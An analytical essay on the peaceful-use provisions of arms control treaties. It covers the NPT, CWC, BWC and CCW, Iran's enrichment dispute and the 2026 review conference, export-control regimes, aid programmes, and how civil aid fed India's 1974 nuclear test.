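India had promised to separate its civil and military programmes, put 14 of 22 reactors under safeguards and sign an additional protocol. It had also promised to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and not to spread enrichment and reprocessing technology. Supporters argued that India would never give up its weapons, so inspecting some of its reactors was better than inspecting almost none. They could also point out that India, unlike Pakistan, had not been the source of a black market in centrifuges.

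Critics thought the exception damaged the bargain with NPT members. Those countries had given up the bomb and opened their whole civil industry to inspection, and India now had much the same access to the reactor market without doing either. Imported fuel for its power stations would also free more of India's scarce uranium for weapons. China then agreed to build more reactors in Pakistan and said an older contract covered them.

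The 2011 criteria narrowed India's 2008 exception slightly by restricting enrichment technology to NPT members, and India complained that this diluted what it had received. The exception is still hard to reconcile with the supply rule that NPT parties endorsed in 1995. It shows that exporters will set aside a condition for a large customer and strategic partner, and it gives countries they refuse a fair reason to call the system selective.

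#### American agreements that rule out enrichment

American companies can export reactors and nuclear fuel only under an agreement between the United States and the recipient's government, known as a 123 agreement after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates accepted one that forbids it to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory. Supporters call this condition the "gold standard". Taiwan accepted a similar ban in 2014.

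The Emirates gave up little they needed by promising not to enrich uranium. They bought four reactors from South Korea and can buy fuel on the world market more cheaply than they could make it. Their agreement with the United States also lets them ask for new terms if it gives another country in the Middle East a better deal. A promise not to enrich does not conflict with Article IV of the NPT, since a state may agree not to exercise a right, and a supplier may attach conditions to its own goods.

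Jordan and Saudi Arabia have resisted a permanent ban on enrichment, and the United States does not ask for one from Japan or the European Union, which already enrich. In November 2025 Washington announced support for a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, while it was demanding that Iran give up enrichment completely. An American official could defend the difference by citing the two countries' safeguards records, but an Iranian would say that it depends on who is an ally. The exception for India makes that charge more plausible.

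### Iran

Iran's best argument for making its own fuel is that foreign suppliers have been unreliable. In the 1970s the Shah's government bought a share in Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, but after the 1979 revolution Iran received no enriched uranium from it. Iranian officials have cited the case ever since as proof that a buyer cannot rely on promises of supply.

The case against Iran begins with concealment. In 2002 an exile group exposed the unfinished enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran replied that the rules that applied to it at the time did not require it to declare a plant until shortly before it brought in nuclear material. That was a reasonable defence for not declaring the plant, but not for importing uranium and carrying out experiments without telling the IAEA. Iran's economic case for enrichment is also weak, because Russia supplies the fuel for Iran's only working nuclear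 power station, at Bushehr.

The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment and imposed sanctions when it refused. UN members must carry out such decisions, and under the UN Charter these obligations prevail over rights in other treaties. So even if Article IV includes a full right to enrich, the Council could lawfully suspend it. Iran has always disputed that the Council had grounds to do so.

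In 2015 Iran and six powers set the legal argument aside. Their agreement let Iran enrich uranium to 3.67 per cent and stockpile up to 300 kilograms. In return for accepting these limits, Iran got relief from sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later and was enriching to 60 per cent by 2021.

#### The end of inspection

The board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations on 12 June 2025, as The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* recounts. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. An Iranian news site published what it presents as the text of a later IAEA report (Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026)), which gives the sequence that followed:

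- The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of June 2025 for their safety.
- On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director-general, replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.
- Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on 9 September on procedures for resuming inspections. Iran declared that agreement void on 20 November.
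- In January 2026 the agency warned that, without information and access, it would be unable to conclude that Iran had not diverted declared material.

UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025 at the request of Britain, France and Germany, though Russia and China do not accept that they are in force. A second American and Israeli campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026.

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council again. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) gives both sides' arguments. The American ambassador, speaking also for Britain, France and Germany, said "safeguards obligations are not optional". Iran's ambassador said safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". The report is unlikely to have much effect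 because Russia and China can veto any action by the Council.

Two months later the positions had barely changed. Iran told the agency that inspections could not resume until the American military threat had ended, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). Inspectors had visited Bushehr in September but had never entered a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan. China and Russia backed Iran's condition in a joint statement, according to *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* from Al-Manar, a Lebanese channel friendly to Tehran.

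JNS reports that Iran has 972 pounds (441 kilograms) of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. If all of it is at 60 per cent, it contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, which is more than ten significant quantities. Without the missing inspections, nobody outside Iran can confirm that this material is being used peacefully, although their absence does not prove that Iran has moved any of it towards a weapon. A country that claims a right to peaceful use can hardly expect others to accept that its use is peaceful without checking.

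The bombing has strengthened Iran's argument. Its delegate told the May conference that the NPT rests on an assurance that nobody will attack peaceful nuclear activities. No article of the treaty gives that assurance, but a government considering whether to open its plants to inspectors will have noticed that two nuclear-armed countries bombed inspected sites, and that one of them, Israel, has never joined the treaty.

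Talks between Washington and Tehran were deadlocked in November 2026. The United States wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its stockpile and not resume enrichment, according to an unnamed source quoted in Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*. Araghchi was willing to negotiate about the uranium enriched to 60 per cent but not to send it abroad. The secretary of Iran's security council repeats this refusal in RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Araghchi also thought the two sides could find a fair formula on enrichment as part of a wider settlement. That leaves more room for compromise than Iran's position at the UN in October, which the state broadcaster PressTV summed up in the headline *No state can rewrite NPT to undermine Tehran’s right to nuclear energy*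 (2026).

### The May 2026 review conference

The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a 13-page first draft early and had cut it to eight pages by the last day. Delegations proposed many changes to its passages on peaceful use. Britain wanted the text to record the British reading of Article IV and to say that safety, security and non-proliferation measures build commercial confidence. Cameroon wanted predictable funding for the IAEA's technical cooperation and clear guidelines for transfers of small reactors. Brazil and Argentina objected to a demand for the "highest levels" of safety and security because countries disagree about what those are. They preferred the phrase "appropriate and effective levels" from 2010.

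The last draft kept a section on peaceful uses. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that it also kept general language on attacks and threats against peaceful nuclear facilities, but no longer mentioned the IAEA's safety principles for Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, which Russia occupies. The draft would have reaffirmed the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). This would not have resolved the dispute over enrichment, because each side finds support in the 2010 text.

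The conference broke down over a paragraph on compliance. *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026) traces how its wording changed. The second revision supported a diplomatic solution and called for cooperation over undeclared nuclear material. The third dropped this and added that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reproduces the final version in full, where that sentence follows a general expression of concern about unresolved safeguards breaches. This paragraph was the only one still in brackets, which mark unagreed text.

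On its face, the sentence placed no new obligation on Iran, because Article II already forbids Iran to acquire nuclear weapons and the paragraph did not mention enrichment. Iran objected to being the only country named. It had already refused any text that mentioned "concerns regarding Iran's nuclear programme", according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*. It also resented the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the American delegation had insisted on naming Iran (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026).

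Viet did not put the draft to the conference. He told reporters that no state had blocked consensus because there was no consensus to block, though he called the Iran wording "a very important reason" for the impasse. The American delegate said his country had been ready to accept the final draft and Iran had held the other members hostage. Iran replied that the two countries that had attacked it were misusing the conference. Elbahtimy says other disagreements could also have prevented the text's adoption, and few delegations liked it by the end.

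The failure is therefore poor evidence that the parties cannot agree on peaceful use. They disagreed about it in committee, but the last obstacle was a dispute between two governments that had recently been at war. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, who has attended seven of these conferences, thinks a review conference cannot settle the Iranian question.

### Chemicals and fermenters

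The Australia Group consists of 42 countries and the European Union. Members require export licences for chemical and biological goods on common lists, which include thiodiglycol and fermenters of 20 litres or more. They also tell each other when they refuse a sale. Other members are then expected to consult the one that refused before approving essentially the same sale, so a single refusal can close much of the market to a buyer.

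An ink company in an Australia Group country needs a licence to export thiodiglycol, even to another CWC member, and its government may refuse the licence if it doubts the buyer.

Critics of this system have included Iran, Cuba, Pakistan and China, often with support from the Non-Aligned Movement, the main grouping of developing countries. Their legal case is strongest under the CWC, because Article XI limits trade restrictions between members and OPCW inspectors already check the buyer's declared plants. They also argue that a group of mostly rich exporters should not decide in private who is trustworthy, and they want the group to keep its 1992 pledge.

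The exporters answer that they need to know where dangerous goods are going in order to fulfil their own duty not to assist weapons programmes. Since 2004, Security Council Resolution 1540 has required every state to have effective export controls on such materials. The exporters can also point to Iraq's purchases from Western companies in the 1980s. A licensing officer can stop a shipment to an undeclared factory, which inspectors checking declarations could miss.

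The case for export controls on treaty members is stronger in biology than in chemistry. A BWC member cannot say that international inspectors have cleared its vaccine institute, because the treaty has no inspectors. In chemistry, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) justifies having export controls, but not necessarily applying the same controls to a fully inspected CWC member as to a state outside the treaty.

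Refusal rates are one way to measure the burden of export controls. Around 2020, the US Commerce Department refused only a few per cent of applications to export dual-use goods of all kinds, and returned a larger share without a decision. If rates for chemical and biological goods are similar, the controls do not amount to a general embargo. But refusal rates can understate the burden, because companies may not apply when they expect a refusal, and some buyers give up during a long delay. Refusals may also fall mainly on a few countries, so a low average across all destinations is weak evidence that an Iranian hospital, for example, can buy a fermenter.

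India criticized supplier groups for years, then adopted their control lists and joined the Australia Group in January 2018. Membership helped its campaign to enter the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India changed its position because, as a growing exporter, it had more to gain from helping to run the controls than from opposing them, not because it had come to see them as lawful.

### The failed BWC protocol

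The talks on a BWC protocol were the best chance to reach a bargain for biology like the CWC's, in which states accept inspection in return for easier trade. A special conference in 1994 instructed an Ad Hoc Group to draft a legally binding instrument that would strengthen compliance and implement Article X, on peaceful exchange. The group met in Geneva from January 1995 under a Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth.

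Export controls divided the delegates throughout the negotiations. Several developing countries wanted the protocol to let a buyer challenge a refused export licence before an international body, and to phase out the Australia Group's controls on trade among the protocol's parties. Exporting countries refused to let other governments review their licensing decisions. They also argued that visits to biological plants could never give as much assurance as inspections of chemical plants, so there was less reason to relax controls in return.

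In March 2001 Tóth presented a compromise text of about 200 pages. Members would declare their biodefence programmes and their most relevant laboratories, receive occasional visits and accept investigations of suspected breaches. A new organisation would run the system and promote cooperation. The text left exporting countries in control of their own licences. Iran, China, Pakistan and others said it neglected their demands on trade.

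On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said that further changes could not save it. The United States had three main objections:

- The measures would not catch a determined cheat. A weapons programme can be small, can share equipment with civil work and can clean up before a visit, so a visit that found nothing might give it false respectability.
- Visits and declarations could expose secret biodefence work and the trade secrets of drug companies.
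- The protocol could weaken the existing system of export controls.

The American objection to the visits was serious, because even a well-equipped inspector may be unable to tell a vaccine plant from a weapons plant that is making vaccine at the time of the visit. Supporters of the protocol replied that declarations and visits would at least make cheating riskier, and that the alternative was no inspection at all. The protocol would also have made it harder for the United States to keep some of its own germ research secret from other governments. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that US agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomblet, and had assembled a small germ factory from commercially available parts to see whether a terrorist could. This work was arguably defensive. The germ factory also illustrates how much ordinary equipment export controls fail to stop.

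Export controls contributed to the failure but probably did not decide it. European Union members, who also belonged to the Australia Group, were willing to keep working from Tóth's text, so its licensing terms were evidently acceptable to some exporters. The United States would still have objected to visits and declarations even if the trade articles had been perfect. But because of the American refusal, no one found out whether Iran and the other critics would have accepted the compromise, and any of them could have blocked it because the group decided by consensus.

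On the last day of the BWC's review conference in December 2001, the American delegation proposed ending the group's mandate. The conference suspended its work for a year and then settled for annual meetings of experts. Members are still negotiating over cooperation and compliance, again by consensus.

### What a diplomat's statement can prove

A conference statement is good evidence of the position a government is willing to defend in public. The British statement of May 2026 shows that Britain rejects a standalone right to enrich, and Britain would be embarrassed to argue the opposite next year. But the statement does not show what the treaty means, because the Vienna rules give weight to later practice only where it reflects agreement among the parties, and the speeches show that the parties disagree about enrichment.

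In 1975 President Ford's administration was willing to consider a multinational reprocessing plant in Iran, then an American ally. Together with the later demands on Iran and the support for South Korea, this suggests that American policy has depended more on how far the United States trusted the government concerned than on any single reading of Article IV. Iran did not need several hundred kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent if it wanted only to fuel Bushehr, though it may have built up the stock for use in bargaining.

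Governments' statements are least reliable as evidence that export controls have done damage. A delegate who says that controls have hampered his or her country's development may be referring to a real refusal, a sale that failed over price, or sanctions unrelated to the treaty. Cuba, for instance, blames the American trade embargo, which Washington imposed for reasons unrelated to biological weapons. A useful complaint would include the goods, the buyer, the date, the reason for the refusal, and whether the buyer found another supplier. Governments seldom publish all of this, because exporters protect commercial secrets and intelligence about buyers, and an importing government may not want to reveal which of its institutes a foreign licensing officer distrusts.

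## What exchange programmes have delivered

Aid is easier to check than complaints about refused exports, because the IAEA and the OPCW report every year what they spent and whom they trained. Both run regular aid programmes, which are small compared with commercial trade. The BWC has no such agency. The NPT also specifically promised help with peaceful nuclear explosions, but no state ever received it.

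### IAEA technical cooperation

The IAEA runs its technical cooperation programme in two-year cycles. A government that wants help first signs an agreement that limits the help to peaceful use and commits the country to the agency's safety standards. A project then goes through several stages:

1. The government and the agency agree on a framework that sets the country's priorities for about five years.
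2. A national liaison officer, often from the country's atomic energy commission, submits project ideas that fit those priorities.
3. Agency staff check whether each idea is feasible and safe, then help to write a plan with a budget and measurable results.
4. A committee of the agency's board examines the whole programme, usually in November, and the board approves it.
5. The agency buys equipment, sends experts and arranges training. It does not hand over cash.

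Most of the money comes from the Technical Cooperation Fund. IAEA members agree on a yearly target and each receives a suggested share, but payment is voluntary. In the early 2020s the target was a little over €90 million a year, and members usually paid more than 90 per cent of it. Recipients also pay 5 per cent of the cost of their national programme, and some donors fund particular projects separately. The agency also approves projects before it has the money for them, and these wait until a donor funds them.

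Developing countries have long objected to this arrangement. The agency pays for safeguards mainly from its regular budget, to which every member must contribute. In the same years, it spent roughly €150 million a year from that budget on safeguards. Delegates from poorer countries therefore argue that the treaty's inspections have secure funding while its benefits depend on goodwill. The regular budget also pays many of the staff who manage technical cooperation, so the contrast is slightly smaller than they suggest.

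The programme helps about 150 countries and territories. Health and nutrition, food and agriculture, and safety make up roughly two-thirds of it, and nuclear power a small part. A typical health project trains medical physicists and supplies equipment for treating cancer. In farming, the agency has promoted the sterile insect technique, in which workers breed a pest, sterilise the males with radiation and release them to mate without producing young. On Zanzibar's main island, this method helped eliminate the tsetse fly in the 1990s, after spraying and trapping had reduced its numbers.

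Divided equally, the fund would give each recipient about €600,000 a year, and a modern radiotherapy machine can cost several times that. The four reactors that the United Arab Emirates ordered from South Korea in 2009 had an initial price of about $20 billion, roughly 200 times the fund's recent annual size. Countries get nuclear power through trade, and the programme mostly helps them with things that reactor vendors have little reason to sell.

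The programme is also a weak reward for joining the NPT. Any IAEA member qualifies, whether or not it has joined the treaty, so India, Israel and Pakistan can all take part. The agency's statute forbids political conditions on aid that conflict with the statute, and many members would resist a rule that excluded countries outside the treaty.

Screening for weapons risks has been uneven. The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in 2009 that the US Department of Energy had reviewed 1,565 project proposals from 1998 to 2006 and found some potential proliferation risk in 43. The IAEA approved 34 of those. The US reviewers had seen only a title for most of the proposals, so neither number is a good measure of the risk. The IAEA's board can refuse or stop projects. It withheld help for Iran's heavy-water reactor at Arak in 2006, and the next year it suspended 22 of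 Iran's 55 projects to comply with UN sanctions. Statistical studies are the way to test whether the aid has brought recipients closer to a bomb.

### Chemistry courses and the OPCW's new centre

The OPCW spends roughly a tenth of its annual budget of about €80 million on international cooperation and assistance. Some of that pays for training in protection against chemical weapons and for help with national laws. The rest goes to peaceful chemistry under Article XI of the CWC, and voluntary contributions add to it.

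The best-known course is the Associate Programme, which began in 2000. Each year it brings about 30 chemists and engineers, mainly from developing countries, to Europe for around ten weeks. They study at the OPCW and a university, then work at a chemical plant. Shorter courses teach laboratory analysis, and the OPCW supports research projects, conference travel and the transfer of used laboratory equipment.

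In May 2023 the OPCW opened its Centre for Chemistry and Technology near The Hague. The centre cost about €34 million, and more than 50 countries and the European Union contributed. It contains the OPCW's laboratory, a store for inspectors' equipment and training rooms. A course there can teach a Kenyan chemist to identify traces of a nerve agent, and the instruments used for training also help the OPCW verify the ban on chemical weapons. Donors that care mostly about verification and governments that want training can therefore support the same building.

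Exchange programmes do not satisfy governments whose main complaint is about export controls. A chemist who returns from a ten-week course may still be unable to import the equipment they learned to use. In 2011 the CWC's annual conference adopted a framework for the full implementation of Article XI, but members have continued to argue about a more detailed plan.

### Mine and ordnance clearance

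The CCW has no clearance agency, so a mine-affected country normally gets help from governments, UN agencies and clearance charities. Countries can describe their needs at the convention's meetings, and a sponsorship programme pays for some delegates to attend.

Clearance receives far more money than the IAEA's fund. *Landmine Monitor*, a yearly survey by campaign groups, estimated total support for mine action in 2023 at just over $1 billion, including what affected countries spent themselves. The money pays for surveying suspected land, removing mines and shells, teaching civilians about the danger and treating the injured. Ukraine received the most foreign money by a wide margin.

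It is unclear how much of this aid the CCW caused. Many donors also belong to the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines, which has its own assistance clause. The United States is a better test because it never joined that convention but belongs to the CCW's amended mines protocol and Protocol V. It has given billions of dollars, more than any other country. But its main programme began in 1993, three years before the amended protocol existed, and in early 2025 it suspended much of the work during a general freeze on foreign aid. Political interest seems to explain both the funding and the suspension better than treaty wording does.

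### Biology without an agency

The BWC has no laboratory, aid department or regular aid fund of its own. Around 2020 its annual budget was about $1.4 million, and much of that paid for meetings. Its secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, has had four staff since the 2022 review conference added one post.

Outside donors therefore pay for most of the activities the unit lists. The European Union funded a 2024 workshop in Qatar for officials from the Middle East and North Africa, and a fellowship for young scientists whose 2025 fellows included one Iraqi and one Jordanian. The Global Partnership, a group of countries that funds work against weapons of mass destruction, supports a four-year project in Africa. These programmes mostly help governments carry out the ban, through workshops on laws and annual reports, and do much less to help organisations such as vaccine institutes obtain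 equipment such as fermenters.

Governments also give each other a great deal of biological help outside the convention. A country can count training another's epidemiologists, or paying for a disease laboratory through the World Health Organization, as peaceful exchange under Article X. Members dispute whether such help fulfils Article X, because they have never agreed on how much help the article requires.

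#### What delegates think Article X requires

A team at Johns Hopkins University investigated that disagreement using quantitative and qualitative methods. The researchers invited 170 people and offices in 85 countries to take part, and promised not to attribute remarks to anyone. Between June 2024 and January 2025 they held 35 interviews with 48 people from 26 countries. Eighteen of the interviews were with people who worked on or with national delegations, seven with staff of international organisations and ten with independent experts.

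The interviewers followed a common guide but let people dwell on what mattered to them. Four researchers then labelled passages with 67 codes, such as "export controls", and counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. They looked most closely at subjects that came up in more than half the interviews, and at those that one group raised much more than another. They also kept some minority views that would not have stood out in the counts.

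Interviewees disagreed most consistently about the purpose of Article X. Many from developing countries described it as half of a bargain in which their countries had given up biological weapons in return for access to biology. Many from richer countries thought the convention was mainly about security and wanted its limited money spent on countering deliberate threats. Donors pointed to how much aid they gave, while recipients pointed to unmet requests. The researchers note that measuring compliance by unmet requests would be absurd, because a single outstanding request could put every member in breach.

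The study also found that the online database members set up to match offers of help with requests worked badly. It held 76 requests and 30 offers. Requests tended to be for equipment and technical capacity, while offers tended to be for help with laws and security. No interviewee could name a partnership it had produced. The secretariat had reportedly arranged some partnerships by introducing governments to each other directly, which suggests that a well-informed official was more useful than the database.

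Export controls had broad support among interviewees, including some from the Non-Aligned Movement, which has often attacked them. Several said that controls made cooperation easier because suppliers could trust the buyer's precautions. This finding calls for caution because the researchers were unable to interview representatives of several of the countries that put most emphasis on peaceful cooperation, especially those that object to controls and sanctions. They used those governments' published statements instead, but could not ask follow-up questions.

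The study has other limits. The sample was not meant to be representative, most invitations went unanswered, and interviewees did not necessarily speak for their governments. Most spoke in English, which was often not their first language. The promise of confidentiality probably made people more candid, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the transcripts. The counts show what these 48 people talked about, not how common a view is among the convention's members.

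Researchers have proposed sorting aid under the BWC into three groups. All members would pay for a small core of work on deliberate biological threats. For wider public health needs, the convention would match countries with voluntary donors. For commercial biotechnology and other aid outside its scope, it would only pass on information. This would give every member a minimum duty it could meet, but the technology transfer that many developing countries want most would fall into the third group, which gets the least support.

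#### The mechanism proposed in 2022

The 2022 review conference decided to develop two new bodies, one to support cooperation under Article X and one to review developments in science. It asked a Working Group of all members, which decides by consensus, to recommend how the bodies should operate. It also gave the group the harder job of discussing compliance and verification.

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which its Brazilian chair issued that October, sets out the cooperation mechanism in detail. It divides the work among several bodies:

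- A Steering Group of 20 member states would choose projects and recommend how to spend the money.
- An Advisory Group of all members would approve the programme as a whole package.
- A voluntary trust fund would pay for the projects, while compulsory contributions would pay for the Steering Group's yearly meeting.
- The secretariat would grow from four staff to seven, partly to run the two mechanisms.

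A health ministry that wanted to improve a laboratory that diagnoses anthrax, for example, would submit a proposal with objectives, a timetable and a budget. The secretariat would help with the design and ask other organisations whether they were already paying for the same thing. If the Steering Group recommended the project and the Advisory Group approved the programme, the ministry's government would sign an agreement with the UN covering practical matters such as visas and customs duties, and later report on the results. All projects would have to respect the ban on biological weapons and on helping others to acquire them.

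The procedure resembles the IAEA's, but it has no technical agency to carry it out. The Steering Group would also work by consensus, so any one of its 20 members could hold up a project.

In the science mechanism, experts would advise members on new risks and benefits in biology. Negotiators have tied it closely to the cooperation mechanism. At the Working Group's session in August 2026, they reordered paragraphs so that the two decisions would mirror each other, according to Richard Guthrie's daily reports in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Governments that mainly want aid and those that mainly want scientific advice can both gain from one agreement, but because the mechanisms are paired, a dispute over either can delay both.

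#### The August 2026 text

CBW Events reported that the Working Group's December 2025 session closed with only about half the draft agreed. The annual meeting of members that followed was due to last three days but ended on the first. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that members could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure.

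By the end of the August 2026 session, negotiators had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text. This figure overstates their progress, because a government may withdraw its consent to any paragraph if members do not accept the whole document. The unfinished parts also include some of the oldest disputes about Article X.

One of these concerns whether contributions to the cooperation fund should be compulsory. India recalled that they were compulsory in the original plan and became voluntary to win consensus. *A visit from the High Representative and a modest change of pace* (CBW Events, 2025) reports that in the previous December's talks, Canada and Sweden had instructions to accept only a voluntary fund. South Africa said its financial rules made voluntary payments difficult and compulsory ones easier. A compulsory fund would be more predictable, but members would have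 to set its budget by consensus, and the sum would probably be low.

In August the United States objected to letting the fund take money from donors that are not members of the convention. The European Union is one such donor, although all its member countries belong. The Netherlands replied that it was unlikely to contribute if the EU could not. Canada and South Africa led talks on the fund and the Steering Group but found no consensus on either.

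Sanctions and export controls caused the other main difficulty. Delegates agreed on a paragraph about restrictions on transfers after its drafters rewrote it to recall what earlier review conferences had said, but they could not settle how the Advisory Group should report on cooperation. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the last meeting, the United States asked to change "should" report to "may" report. Iran wanted a stronger verb, evidently "will". Cuba asked to replace "challenges" to cooperation with "obstacles", since "obstacles" suggests more strongly that another government put them there.

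These choices of verb would affect whether a country could count on a yearly public account of its complaints, but would not by themselves deliver any equipment. During the December 2025 session, one delegate remarked bitterly in a corridor that people dying of preventable diseases would be grateful for the time spent naming a meeting.

The tenth and last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about an agreement but warned that without one "the whole process risks imploding". Even if negotiators complete a text, the 2027 review conference would have to decide on it, and donors would then have to pay into the fund before Article X had an aid programme of its own.

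### Peaceful nuclear explosions: a promise nobody used

Article V of the NPT, on peaceful nuclear explosions, is an extreme case of a promise that delivered nothing. It offered members without nuclear weapons the "potential benefits" of such explosions at a price that excluded research and development costs. "As soon as possible" after the treaty came into force, members were to negotiate an agreement on an international body to handle requests. A country could also arrange explosions directly with a nuclear power.

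In 1968 this looked like a valuable concession. The US Atomic Energy Commission had been running Project Plowshare since 1957 to develop civil uses for nuclear explosives. Its engineers hoped to dig harbours and a second canal across Central America, and to break up rock that held natural gas. A bomb delivers a lot of energy for its size and price, so in theory it could move earth much more cheaply than machines.

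The tests did not fulfil these hopes. In 1962 the Sedan explosion in Nevada made a crater about 100 metres deep and 390 metres wide, but spread radioactive dust across several states. The 1963 treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water made large excavations harder, because it also forbade underground explosions that sent radioactive debris across a border. Three explosions in New Mexico and Colorado between 1967 and 1973 released natural gas, but the gas was slightly radioactive and nobody wanted to buy it. The United States ended the programme in 1977, after 27 tests and no commercial projects.

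The Soviet Union went much further, with more than 120 explosions for civil purposes between 1965 and 1988. Engineers sealed several burning gas wells with nuclear blasts after other methods had failed, and used the shock waves from other blasts to map rock deep underground. But some sites leaked radiation, and a plan to blast a canal between two rivers stopped after one trial.

The IAEA prepared for its expected role by holding technical meetings and drawing up guidelines for observing explosions. In 1975 its board created an advisory group on the subject. Planners considered using nuclear explosions to dig a canal in Thailand and another in Egypt that would have carried seawater to a desert basin to generate electricity. Neither project went ahead. NPT members never concluded the special agreement that Article V called for, and no country obtained a nuclear explosion under the article.

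The promise still gave official standing to the idea that a nuclear explosion could be peaceful, and India used that description for its 1974 test. Governments negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests then had to decide whether to allow civil explosions. China wanted to keep them lawful and gave way only in June 1996, near the end of the talks.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would forbid every nuclear explosion, whatever its purpose. It is not in force because several countries that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so. In 2000 the NPT's review conference nevertheless agreed that members should interpret Article V in light of the test ban. That was easier than removing the article, since a majority of the NPT's parties must approve any amendment, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's board.

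Article V made a permanent promise about one application, peaceful nuclear explosions, while engineers were still finding out whether it worked. Article IV has lasted better because it protects peaceful nuclear energy in general. The IAEA could expand cancer treatment and insect control as their value became clear, without anyone having to predict in 1968 which would succeed. But a general clause is less useful to a country that wants a specific commitment, and the countries that pressed for Article V had reason to think a vaguer promise would bring them nothing.

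Two features limited the damage. The article referred to "potential" benefits, so the nuclear powers had not guaranteed any. They also kept control of the explosives, so a mistaken forecast about canals did not give other countries bombs. If Brazil had won the right to make its own devices, the same mistake would have been far more dangerous and much harder to reverse.

The test-ban treaty handles the uncertainty in the opposite way, by requiring a government that believes in nuclear excavation to show its value first. Civil nuclear explosions would be illegal once the treaty came into force. Ten years later, a review conference could consider allowing them if a member asked. The conference would have to agree by consensus, and members would then have to amend the treaty in a way that prevented any military benefit.

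## Civil programmes that were used for weapons

India exploded a nuclear device beneath the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974 and called the test peaceful. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor near Bombay that Canada had supplied as aid. Iraq, North Korea and the Soviet Union also pursued weapons alongside civil programmes or under cover of them. These countries had made different promises at the time, and civil aid contributed far more in some cases than in others.

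### India and a Canadian reactor

Canada promised India the CIRUS reactor on 28 April 1956 under the Colombo Plan, an aid scheme for South and South-East Asia. India was to use it only for peaceful purposes, according to the summary in *CIRUS Reactor* (1956). India provided the site, labour and local materials, while Canada paid the external costs of design and manufacture and sent experts to train the staff. The United States supplied heavy water, which the reactor needed to run, in return for a similar promise of peaceful use. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation With India* records that American nuclear laboratories also admitted Indian scientists.

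Neither supplier defined "peaceful" or secured much of a right to inspect, partly because the IAEA did not yet exist. Stewart (2025) writes in *Finally a functional regime* that the reactor had no safeguards. The National Security Archive describes the safeguards as minimal, which fits better with the visits that Canadian inspectors made. Canada still had some leverage before the reactor started up, because the two governments had not settled who would supply the fuel. But Canadian officials felt they had to reach an agreement, because they feared that the reactor would fail without their advisers and fuel and damage Canada's prestige.

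Both suppliers had years of warning. In June 1968 Canadian inspectors saw data suggesting that India was moving towards a nuclear device, according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022). In November 1970 the United States told India in writing that it would not regard making plutonium for any nuclear explosive as a peaceful use of the heavy water. Canadian prime minister Pierre Trudeau gave a similar warning after India stopped publishing its plutonium figures. In 1972 Canada's nuclear regulator thought India could easily divert enough material for a first device and record it as scrap or processing losses.

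India had refused to join the NPT, so the legal dispute was about its promises of 1956. India argued that an explosion for peaceful purposes was a peaceful use. That reading had some plausibility while the United States was itself studying nuclear excavation, but both suppliers had rejected it by 1974. Raja Ramanna, who led the Indian project, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb.

Indian officials had said openly that they were studying peaceful nuclear explosions. On the day of the test, an American diplomat reviewed India's earlier statements and found "no dissimulation" (Schneider (1974), in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*). The test still surprised American intelligence. According to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), a Japanese diplomat had correctly named the Thar Desert as the test site two years earlier.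 American analysts put the chance that India had decided to test at "roughly even". President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger had little interest in the NPT, so a better forecast might have changed nothing.

Canada stopped sending India reactor fuel and equipment, and the Soviet Union took over as supplier. The United States halted its own nuclear exports only a few years later (Kerr, *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, 2011). In August 1974, an American official had argued that the United States should at least confront India about the heavy water, because silence would put similar agreements with other countries at risk (Atomic Energy Commission, *Staff Paper on NSSM 156*, 1974).

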